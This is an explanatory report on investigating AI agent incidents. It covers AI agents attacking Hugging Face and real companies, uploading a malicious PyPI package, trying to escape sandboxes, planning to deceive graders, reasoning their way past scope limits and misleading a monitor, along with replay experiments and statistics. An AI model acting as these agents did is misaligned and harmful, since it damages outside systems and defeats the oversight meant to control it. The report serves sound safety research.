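The instructions also had an unexpected effect. According to METR, they told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed a grader would check their transcripts for the intended method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined grader worked. If they hadn't believed in it, many might have submitted the answer on the first day and stopped.

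### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

Researchers have more control when they design the tests themselves. *SchemeArena* (2026) studies scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that its operators don't want. It varies the agent's goals, the hints it receives, the pressure on it and the oversight it faces, so researchers can study each factor separately. It also distinguishes propensity (whether an agent schemes of its own accord) from capability (whether it can scheme with guidance). Another model, GPT-4o, generates the output of every tool the agent calls, which removes one source of differences between runs but also means the agents act in a simulated world.

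*Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on largely the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The questions tested for bias, untruthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). On average, the ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which divides a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, mainly because dividing the question usually removed its multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different question from the one in the test.

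The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8, an average improvement of one point across the two. An investigator needs to know how the set-up affects the model in the incident, because a small average effect across several models is poor evidence that the set-up didn't matter.

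These questions never give a model the chance to attack anyone, so the small averages may not apply to agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* itself cites an evaluation by Yin and colleagues of agents that control a body. Across its 750 tasks, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

The scoring method can affect results as much as the scaffold does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that identifying refusals by keyword, instead of asking a model to judge them, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. OpenAI's hundredfold drop also depends on what its evaluation counts as compromising a system, and OpenAI has not published that definition.

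### Agents in teams

A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs. Even a program that caught 27 of the 28 cases in the test data without a single false alarm would have cost $1,445 per patient.

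The teams generally gave up more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So even for one model, the effect of working in a team on one task doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

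Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

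That analysis is only suggestive. The model that read the transcripts was given each run's final score in advance, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. The researchers also didn't control which agents tested the program, so some other difference between the runs could explain both the testing and the score. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

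The better evidence comes from changes the researchers made to the teams. Group chats and peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix combined a written safety specification with a "safety lead", one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to roughly the single-agent level with every model. In an incident involving a team without such a lead, a model could look careless when the real problem was how someone had divided the work.

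*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that runs jobs on a shared overnight budget. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when one Opus 5 agent served everyone. Much of the shortfall came from poor coordination rather than misconduct. In teams of 16, for example, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents ever did anything.

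Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. A test with one agent and one user would have missed this behavior because there would have been no other users' jobs to interfere with.

Instructions made a large difference in another setting, where patients' agents compete for appointments at a full clinic. Three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent handling every patient. Paliskara and colleagues tested three bundles of instructions, all of which included a rule against offering urgent patients alternatives, such as a waiting list, in place of an appointment. For Opus 5, the three bundles produced results within two points of each other, so the shared rule probably accounts for most of the improvement. Its separate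 effect is unknown because no bundle omitted it, but testing three bundles still reveals more than OpenAI's single comparison.

Group influence led agents in the sepsis teams to do too little about a shared problem, but on OpenAI's message board it led agents to join in with something they had recognised as wrong. One agent paused because an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

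METR found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The models didn't change during those hours, so the likely causes are the new method and the messages from other agents, which are hard to separate because they arrived together. METR studied only agents that used the board, and the 90% figure covers only those that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, so it leaves out agents that looked at the board and soon left. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and warns that its analysis probably contains undetected errors.

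### Changing the agent's choice or blocking its action

A system prompt changes what the model chooses to do, while a filter or approval step stops a command after the agent has chosen it. Companies often call both of them safeguards.

Suppose the retailer's agent tries to delete the orders database in 120 of every 1,000 runs. A new prompt that cuts the attempts to 6 would leave 6 deletions, and so would an approval step that blocks 114 of the 120 attempts. But only the prompt makes the agent less likely to attempt a deletion in that set-up. With the approval step, the agent still makes 120 attempts, all of which would succeed if the step failed. A test of conduct therefore has to count attempts as well as completed actions.

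Safeguards are less likely to stop an agent that keeps trying. An approval step that misses 5% of harmful commands will stop a single attempt 95% of the time. If the agent tries 20 different harmful commands and the misses are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. One of OpenAI's agents showed similar persistence in July, when it found a way around the outbound network controls that had blocked it.

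OpenAI tested its blocking safeguards by applying its auto-review system, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions, to records of the July runs. It found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This is good evidence that the reviewer can recognise such actions, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done after a first refusal. They might have given up or looked for a route that the reviewer didn't cover.

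OpenAI's production classifiers would also have flagged the ExploitGym work, but they would probably have stopped the legitimate test along with the attack. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert doesn't change the agent's choice or block its action, so its value depends on how people respond. In June, on-call staff had let a run continue after a security alert.

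A safeguard that blocks actions can also affect an agent's choices if the agent knows about it. The agent may become more careful, or it may try to deceive the reviewer, as OpenAI's agents planned to deceive the grader. *SchemeArena* examines whether awareness of monitoring suppresses scheming. An investigator could separate the effect of blocking from the effect of awareness by running the agent with a reviewer it doesn't know about, and again with a warning about a reviewer that isn't there.

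### Is conduct that depends on a prompt still the model's fault?

Even if a different set-up can reduce break-ins a hundredfold, the model may be at fault as well as OpenAI's test set-up, because a model shouldn't need a special prompt to stop it from attacking another company's servers.

The Hugging Face case gives this objection a good deal of support. The agents' instructions already limited them to one flaw in one piece of software. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they realised it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, and it was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of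 probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to IM1.

So the model probably had a habit before the test that a product's set-up might have suppressed but would not have removed. Developers who build their own agents often write their own system prompts, and a habit like this could reappear in any of those agents.

Instructions also describe what a model is allowed to do. Breaking into a server is a crime unless it is part of an authorised test, and an agent may have only its instructions to distinguish the two cases. If it attacks the wrong server because its instructions misdescribed the test, the person who wrote them bears much of the responsibility.

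An investigator can separate these cases by checking whether the problem is fixed by adding a missing fact to the prompt or by adding a restriction. The retailer's engineers could first tell the agent that the orders database is in use. If the deletions stop, the agent had lacked information, and the fault lies mainly in the original instructions. If they stop only after the engineers also forbid deletions without permission, the agent deleted data it knew was in use, which is a weakness in the model. Anthropic uses a similar method when it replays edited versions of its own incidents.

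By this standard, the Hugging Face attack reflects badly on the model, because many agents had written in their reasoning that the company was outside their task. But the model and the set-up can both be but-for causes of the attack. The finding that "this model tends to break into other systems" is incomplete without the rate with the short prompt and the rate with the product's prompt, each reported with its scaffold and running time.

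## What do replays of an incident with one thing changed show?

An incident record shows what one agent did once, with every possible cause present at the same time. To find which causes mattered, investigators can rerun the model from a chosen point in the record with one thing changed, and count how often it still takes the harmful action.

Suppose the retailer's engineers cut the record of Tuesday night just before the agent sent the deletion command. They first let the same model continue from that point 100 times with nothing changed, because the deletion may have been a fluke. It deletes the database in 70 replays. They then add one line to the last output the agent read, stating that the shop is still taking orders through this database, and run another 100 replays. If the number of deletions falls to 10, the missing fact was a but-for cause of most deletions at that point. If it stays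 near 70, the agent would have deleted the database whether or not it knew the shop was still using it.

The replays can't use the real tools, because a replay could then delete a real database. The engineers can stop each replay at the model's next command and read it without running it. To follow the model for longer, they have a second model write plausible output for each command. A third model, the *grader*, usually sorts the results, because people can't read thousands of continuations.

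### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real internet

The fullest published example is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). In one of its cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during an exercise. The researchers cut the record of that exercise at action 58, when the model was still exploring its surroundings, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. At each point they altered or inserted a tool output to include signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a simulation. They then sampled the model's next five turns.

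At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs that it was real, and in about 88% of replays with them. The model kept acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, with no clear difference between the versions.

This result undermines Anthropic's July explanation that the model attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. If that belief had caused the attacks, weakening it should have reduced them. But the jump to 88% may overstate how far the belief had weakened, because saying that a target "might" be real is a small concession. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of the replays whether its actions could affect real people or systems, the share of yes answers rose only from 10% to 17%, and the error bars overlapped.

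A blunter edit did work. It added one line to the top of a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line in place, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. So Mythos 5 could act on the fact that a target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also tested a reminder, in the user's turn, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The wording was the same each time, so the drop came from the model's intervening work. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". Most of the drop came with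 the first turn, so the rate may level off, but Anthropic didn't test the hundreds of turns that separate an opening instruction from a late decision in a real run.

Another comparison tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. In the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the system as real for about 1% of its actions. This suggests that the model did not lack the ability, but the comparison changed two things at once. The copies had no history of hacking, and they were asked whether the system was real. Nobody asked the model this in the original run, and its reasoning did not address the question 27% of the time.

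Pausing the original run and asking a question partly separates the two. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and by the time the package went online, around action 1,400, it was close to zero. Then the software replaced the long record with a summary, and the figure rose to about 40%. The model's history clearly affected its answers, even when someone did ask.

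### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the part of the run where the model found the company's website, both unedited and with three different additions.

| Addition to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the real company |
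|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding proof that the business was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already accepted that. When asked directly, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and operating. It also said in 75% of answers that it had permission, usually reasoning that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission. But it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

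The causes therefore differ between the two models. Opus 4.7 had correct facts about its target but carelessly assumed it had permission, and a clear prohibition corrected that assumption. In its July post, Anthropic suggested that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The replays support that for Opus 4.7 but only partly for Mythos 5, because a reminder lost more than half its effect on that model within three turns.

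The banner also changed more than one thing, because it combined three statements: this was a production system, nobody had authorised access, and access was forbidden. To find out whether a fact is enough to change the model's behaviour or an order is necessary, an investigator would have to test each statement separately.

### The research model and the chance to stop

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. But when Anthropic ran unedited replays from the point where the model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them.

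The model might still have stopped eventually, despite the low stopping rate over ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. That chance would be much lower if its decisions were strongly linked, so that once it decided to continue, it kept doing so. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

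Whether the model stopped did depend on evidence. When the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, the stopping rate fell to zero. They also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model stopped every time. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. These effects are the largest in the study but also the least natural, because the researchers supplied the conclusion that the model had failed to reach by itself.

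The most useful edit for test designers gave the model permission to quit. The model had started looking for other targets after the test environment shut down the machine it was supposed to attack. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task with a certain command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. In replays from the moment the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, after it had deliberated at length about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

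The missing exit was therefore a but-for cause of this incident, or close to one. The edit gave the model a working command for abandoning the task, permission to use it and a promise of no penalty, so the replays can't show whether the model needed all three. Permission alone may not be enough. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task it had accidentally made impossible, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working.

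### AISI's replays of its own incident

AISI used a somewhat different method on the run in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public project. When a run gets too long for a model to process in full, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary at the point where the model was about to submit its code. They first removed words such as "persona" and "sim", which it had used for real people and systems. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and ran each replay for up to 50 turns.

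With about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model continued in 3 of 25.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why this seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line stopped the upload. Anthropic's line came in the latest tool output, while AISI's facts were spread through a long summary. Anthropic followed the model for five turns and AISI for up to 50, which gave it more time to talk itself into continuing. AISI also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Position and length are the most likely explanations, given how quickly the scope reminder's effect faded, but nobody has tested both edits in the same record.

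Investigators often begin by asking the agent why it did something, so the gap between the model's answers and its actions matters to them. Mythos 5's answers improved as the facts accumulated, but its conduct didn't change. An interview with the model would have suggested that a better-informed agent would have stopped.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe the pattern as *motivated reasoning*. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5's most common one, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects contain one too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a model that was just bad at reasoning should have made some mistakes in the other direction. However,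 the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and they may have been quicker to notice weak arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and its own operations. A month later, it described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment renamed these issues "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" and examined them at length. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on the models' own statements.

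The replays were a large part of the reason. The July account relied on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Reading that reasoning more closely could raise doubts about the belief but couldn't show whether the model would have behaved differently without that belief.

Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and calls the configuration error the "proximate cause". The open connection and the model's conduct can both be but-for causes. None of these replays closed the connection, and none needed to, since without it an agent can't publish to PyPI unless it finds another route. The finding about conduct did need the experiments, and they support it well for Mythos 5. The support is weaker for the research model, because the lack of an exit explains a good deal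 of its conduct. Anthropic also rated that case as less worrying.

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that it now regards as a mistake. It had trained one version of the model with some early exercises in respecting boundaries, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic suspected that such exercises made the model lazy, and it released a version trained without them. It later took a copy from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. This experiment resembles a replay of the training rather than the incident, and it suggests that the biased reasoning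 depends partly on what developers reward.

### What stays the same in every replay

A replay keeps everything before the cut, including the agent's earlier misconduct. The model reads a record in which it has apparently already decided to attack, and it may continue because it is following that pattern. Anthropic lists this as a limit of its method. In separate tests by UK AISI, none of the models sabotaged research work unprompted, but when a run already contained sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time.

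The rates from replays therefore apply only to runs that reach the point where the replay starts. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 full runs, but in replays from just before the attack, it continued in all 25. To estimate how often an incident will happen, an investigator needs both the chance that a run reaches that point and the chance that the model continues from there.

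Starting from the beginning avoids the problem, but then everything has to be simulated. Anthropic built misconfigured capture-the-flag tasks that could only be solved by going out of scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That rate also doesn't predict how often such actions would happen in real use, because the model running the simulation was used to bring out bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks combine these conditions.

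Simulated tool outputs are another weakness. A model that simulates responses from websites and other tools will sometimes write one that is too neat or contradicts an earlier one, and the agent may then realize that the environment is fake. A replay is somewhat less exposed to this problem than a full simulation, because the outputs before it departs from the original run are mostly real, but this advantage shrinks with every simulated turn.

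The graders can also make mistakes, and Anthropic could not check all their verdicts by hand. It trusts comparisons between versions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict should be too strict with both. That reasoning fails if the edit affects the grader as well as the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews records for dangerous behaviour, shows how this could happen. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the agent's references to a simulation led it to conclude that no harm was occurring. When the agent's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A grader should therefore judge the agent's actions separately from its explanation of them.

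### Models that suspect a test

An agent's suspicions about a replay can distort the result in either direction. If it thinks the systems around it are fake, it may do things it would not do to real ones, so the replay tends to overstate the danger. The replay tends to understate the danger if the agent thinks someone is testing its conduct, because it may then behave better than usual.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is hard to handle in these incidents because it was part of the original event. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly said that the real internet was simulated, and in a replay the same statement would be correct. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that misconduct should still count as evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that models expressed this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Even so, they left OpenAI's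 GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often suspected it was in a simulation. In a separate set of simulated hacking tasks, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated.

The second suspicion probably distorted the results for Mythos 5 very little, since the model mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of its runs on those tasks. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. It may have suspected a test during the runs without saying so, or the question may have prompted the suspicion.

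Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

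Investigators could get that estimate from replays by varying how much the scenario looks like a test. They could run one version with an obvious sign that it is a test, one without it and one with added signs of ordinary use, then compare the rates of harm. Anthropic did something similar with its questions. When it told Mythos 5 that an answer was a private note which operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. More realistic simulations also help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Those models date from April or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

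### How many replays are enough?

The number of replays needed depends on the size of the effect and how rare the behaviour is. Fewer than 20 replays of each version give a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 69% from one of 23%, as with the banner shown to Opus 4.7. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 replays of each version.

The Opus 4.7 percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version. If that was the number, chance is very unlikely to explain the fall from 69% to 23%. The comparison between 69% and 67% is much less certain. With 48 replays per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 20 points, so the registration record may still have had a moderate effect.

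A result of zero also has a margin of error. If a model has a chance *p* of doing harm in each independent run, the chance of seeing no harm in 150 runs is (1 − *p*)^150. That equals 5% when *p* is about 2%, so after 150 clean runs the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit. The 48 replays with the operator's note showed a rate of 0%, but the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

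A 2% incident rate is negligible in a small experiment but serious in a large deployment, where 20,000 agents would cause about 400 incidents. Investigators would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

In AISI's experiment, the agent attacked in 3 of 25 runs despite an instruction not to. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, which is too wide a range for a forecast, but it shows that the instruction sometimes fails.

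These margins all apply to one point in one record. Anthropic notes in one of its analyses that samples drawn from the same action are highly correlated, so collecting more adds little precision. If the retailer's engineers have capacity for 1,000 replays, they will usually learn more by running 50 at each of 20 points, including some before anything went wrong, than by running all 1,000 at the moment of the deletion.

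## Would a different model have done the same in the same setting?

Besides changing an agent's circumstances one at a time, an investigator can replay the incident with the same circumstances and a different model. Suppose the retailer's engineers run the old model with the wide account, the same scaffold and Tuesday night's records. If it deletes the orders database about as often as the new one, the change of model made little difference. If it hardly ever does, the model mattered. But the two models probably differ in both capability and propensity, so the engineers can't tell from the swap alone which difference was responsible.

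### The seven models in AISI's test

AISI unintentionally ran something close to this experiment when it tested seven models on the same two cyber ranges with the same open connection. The totals in its report imply that agents went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Counting runs is safer than counting actions because most of Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions belonged to one agent's long campaign. Comparing 17 with GPT-5.6 Sol's two would count much the same decision repeatedly.

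If the runs were independent, Mythos 5's true incident rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from about 0.1% to 15%. Two equally prone models would produce a split this lopsided towards Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. The 44 clean runs average only about nine for each of the five models, and a model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would get through nine runs without an incident 12% of the time. As a group, the five models were clearly less prone to incidents than Mythos 5, but there are too few runs to show this for any one of them.

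The runs were not independent, however, because later agents used accounts that one agent had left for them on GitHub. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a Mythos 5 agent also exposed a GitHub access token on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board.

This matters for the statistics because several of the nine affected runs may share one cause. Suppose, for illustration, that five of them went out of scope only because the agent found the token. Without those five, Mythos 5 has 4 affected runs out of 38, against 1 out of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time.

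AISI's set-up also changed during the test. An agent that started late could find a working account and an invitation to use it, which weren't there for the first agents. If most of one model's runs came late, part of the difference between the models would come from what they found on GitHub. This doesn't excuse the later agents, since taking over an account without permission was out of scope, but their conduct is evidence of how they act in an easier situation. To compare models fairly, testers would need to run them in random order and clear away everything each agent left behind, which is difficult on the real internet.

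The attack on Hugging Face has the same problem on a much larger scale, since about 1,200 agents shared a board. METR's estimate that OpenAI's internal research model, IM1, powered about 95% of the attacking agents is also a share of the attackers, not the rate at which IM1's agents attacked. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. If IM1 powered 95% of those too, its agents were no more likely to attack than the rest, but if it powered half of them, its agents were 19 times as likely.

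A third OpenAI model later provided a rough comparison. On 19 July, agents running on this internal model, which had different final training, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store. OpenAI says the later agents used these to regain administrator access to the store. So at least one other model did something similar in the same setting, although the earlier agents had already done the hardest part.

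### Eight Claude models in simulated incidents

Every run of a simulation starts fresh. After its incidents, Anthropic built three simulated scenarios and ran eight of its released models through them. In each scenario, one model plays the surroundings, including websites and people, and tries to get the model being tested to behave badly.

In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lies outside the permitted scope, on a simulated internet. The result is the share of runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The sandbox scenario uses ordinary work in software engineering, data engineering and the running of computer systems. The agent can't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, and the result is the share of runs in which it tries. The third scenario is a simplified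 version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's charts give these results, listed roughly from the oldest model to the newest:

| Model | Severe harm, capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
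| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out by far more than chance could explain in the capture-the-flag scenario, but not in the other two. In the sandbox chart, Sonnet 4.6 is well above it, at 70% to 59%, and Opus 4.6 is just below it, although the caption calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape. In the Hugging Face scenario, all eight models tie at zero. Both results conflict with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models "across all replications".

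Anthropic states that its newer models are an improvement, but that also depends on which older model they are compared with. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5, but somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They did better than every older model in the table only in the sandbox scenario.

What the models believed complicates the capture-the-flag figures. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, and the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they said that the environment was a simulation. Their rate is therefore the product of two others:

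share of harmful runs = share of runs in which the model calls the environment fake × share of those runs in which it then does harm

Mythos 5.1's 33% could come from calling the environment fake in 60% of runs and doing harm in 55% of those, or from 90% and 37%. These splits are invented, but they would predict different conduct on the real internet, where the outcome depends on how often the model *wrongly* decides that its surroundings are fake. Being good at spotting simulations could even make a model score worse here. According to Anthropic, the newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and did harm less often after reaching that conclusion.

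Mythos 5 also reasoned, in 24% of its harmful runs (about 20% of all its runs), that the infrastructure was real but the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 never did severe harm while reasoning this way, so Mythos 5 still looks worse if we exclude every run in which it reasoned that the whole environment was simulated.

The set-up also isn't fully fixed. Another model simulates the surroundings and responds to whatever the tested model does, so two models can begin with the same task and soon face different obstacles. For reasons like this, Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of its models. The gap between 82% and 33% is large enough to be informative despite this, unlike the one between 33% and 31%.

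### Other models at the same point in the record

Replays can control the situation more closely, because every model starts from an identical record. Anthropic cut the records of three of its incidents, each just before a harmful action, and had nine models each produce a single next turn. The nine were the eight models in the table and the internal research model from one of the incidents.

In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to uploading a malicious package, it held back about 23% of the time. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back every time, and most of the other models did so in more than half of their replays. An investigator with only this record would conclude that the incident depended heavily on which model was used.

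The models ranked differently on the research model's record. At the point where that model had begun to attack neighbouring systems, Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model itself went ahead in nearly every replay. Sonnet 5 held back in about a quarter of replays, and the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in about 85%. Swapping in Opus 5 would probably have prevented the harmful step in one incident and made no difference in the other, so a model's good conduct at one decision is a poor guide to its conduct at another. Mythos 5.1 was the most consistent, holding back in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of each of the three records.

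These comparisons are biased against the original models. Anthropic chose each starting point because the original model had gone ahead there, which tends to select moments when that model was especially likely to do so. Another test had the opposite bias because it began where the research model had stopped after recognising a real company. It followed each model for several turns, and the research model still backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14%, Mythos 5 in under 1% and the other six models in none.

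In most of these replays, the replacement model also takes over after misconduct that it didn't commit. Opus 5 might never have reached the point of attacking neighbouring systems if it had worked on the task from the start. The swap shows what it would do if it took over halfway, a realistic question for a company that changes models during a long task. It doesn't measure how likely Opus 5 would have been to cause the incident.

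### More capable models do not always behave worse

If misconduct came mainly from capability, stronger models should misbehave more than weaker ones. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable model in its comparison, never tried to leave its sandbox, while Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. In the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less than half as often as its direct predecessor, Mythos 5.

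Models of similar ability also behaved differently. Anthropic considers its internal research model roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capability. When asked about its reasoning afterwards, the research model reported at least some bias every time. Mythos 5 did so in only about 23% of its answers to a similar question from Anthropic about its own record. At OpenAI, IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but led most of the attack. Scale is only a rough guide to ability, though, and IM1 may have been better at hacking.

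So two models can behave very differently in the same set-up because they differ in propensity. Calling this a "capability effect" because one model is newer would be a mistake, and could lead a company to restrict strong models when a weaker one is more likely to misbehave.

Capability still limits what a model can do wrong. AISI's five clean models may have had better habits than Mythos 5, or some of them may have been too weak to reach the point of considering whether to deceive a maintainer. Anthropic made the simulated break-ins in its Hugging Face scenario easy so that a clean result would reflect unwillingness more than lack of skill. An investigator can test whether a model that stayed within bounds was capable of the harmful step by telling it to carry out that step in an authorised copy of the system. If it succeeds, its good record came from propensity.

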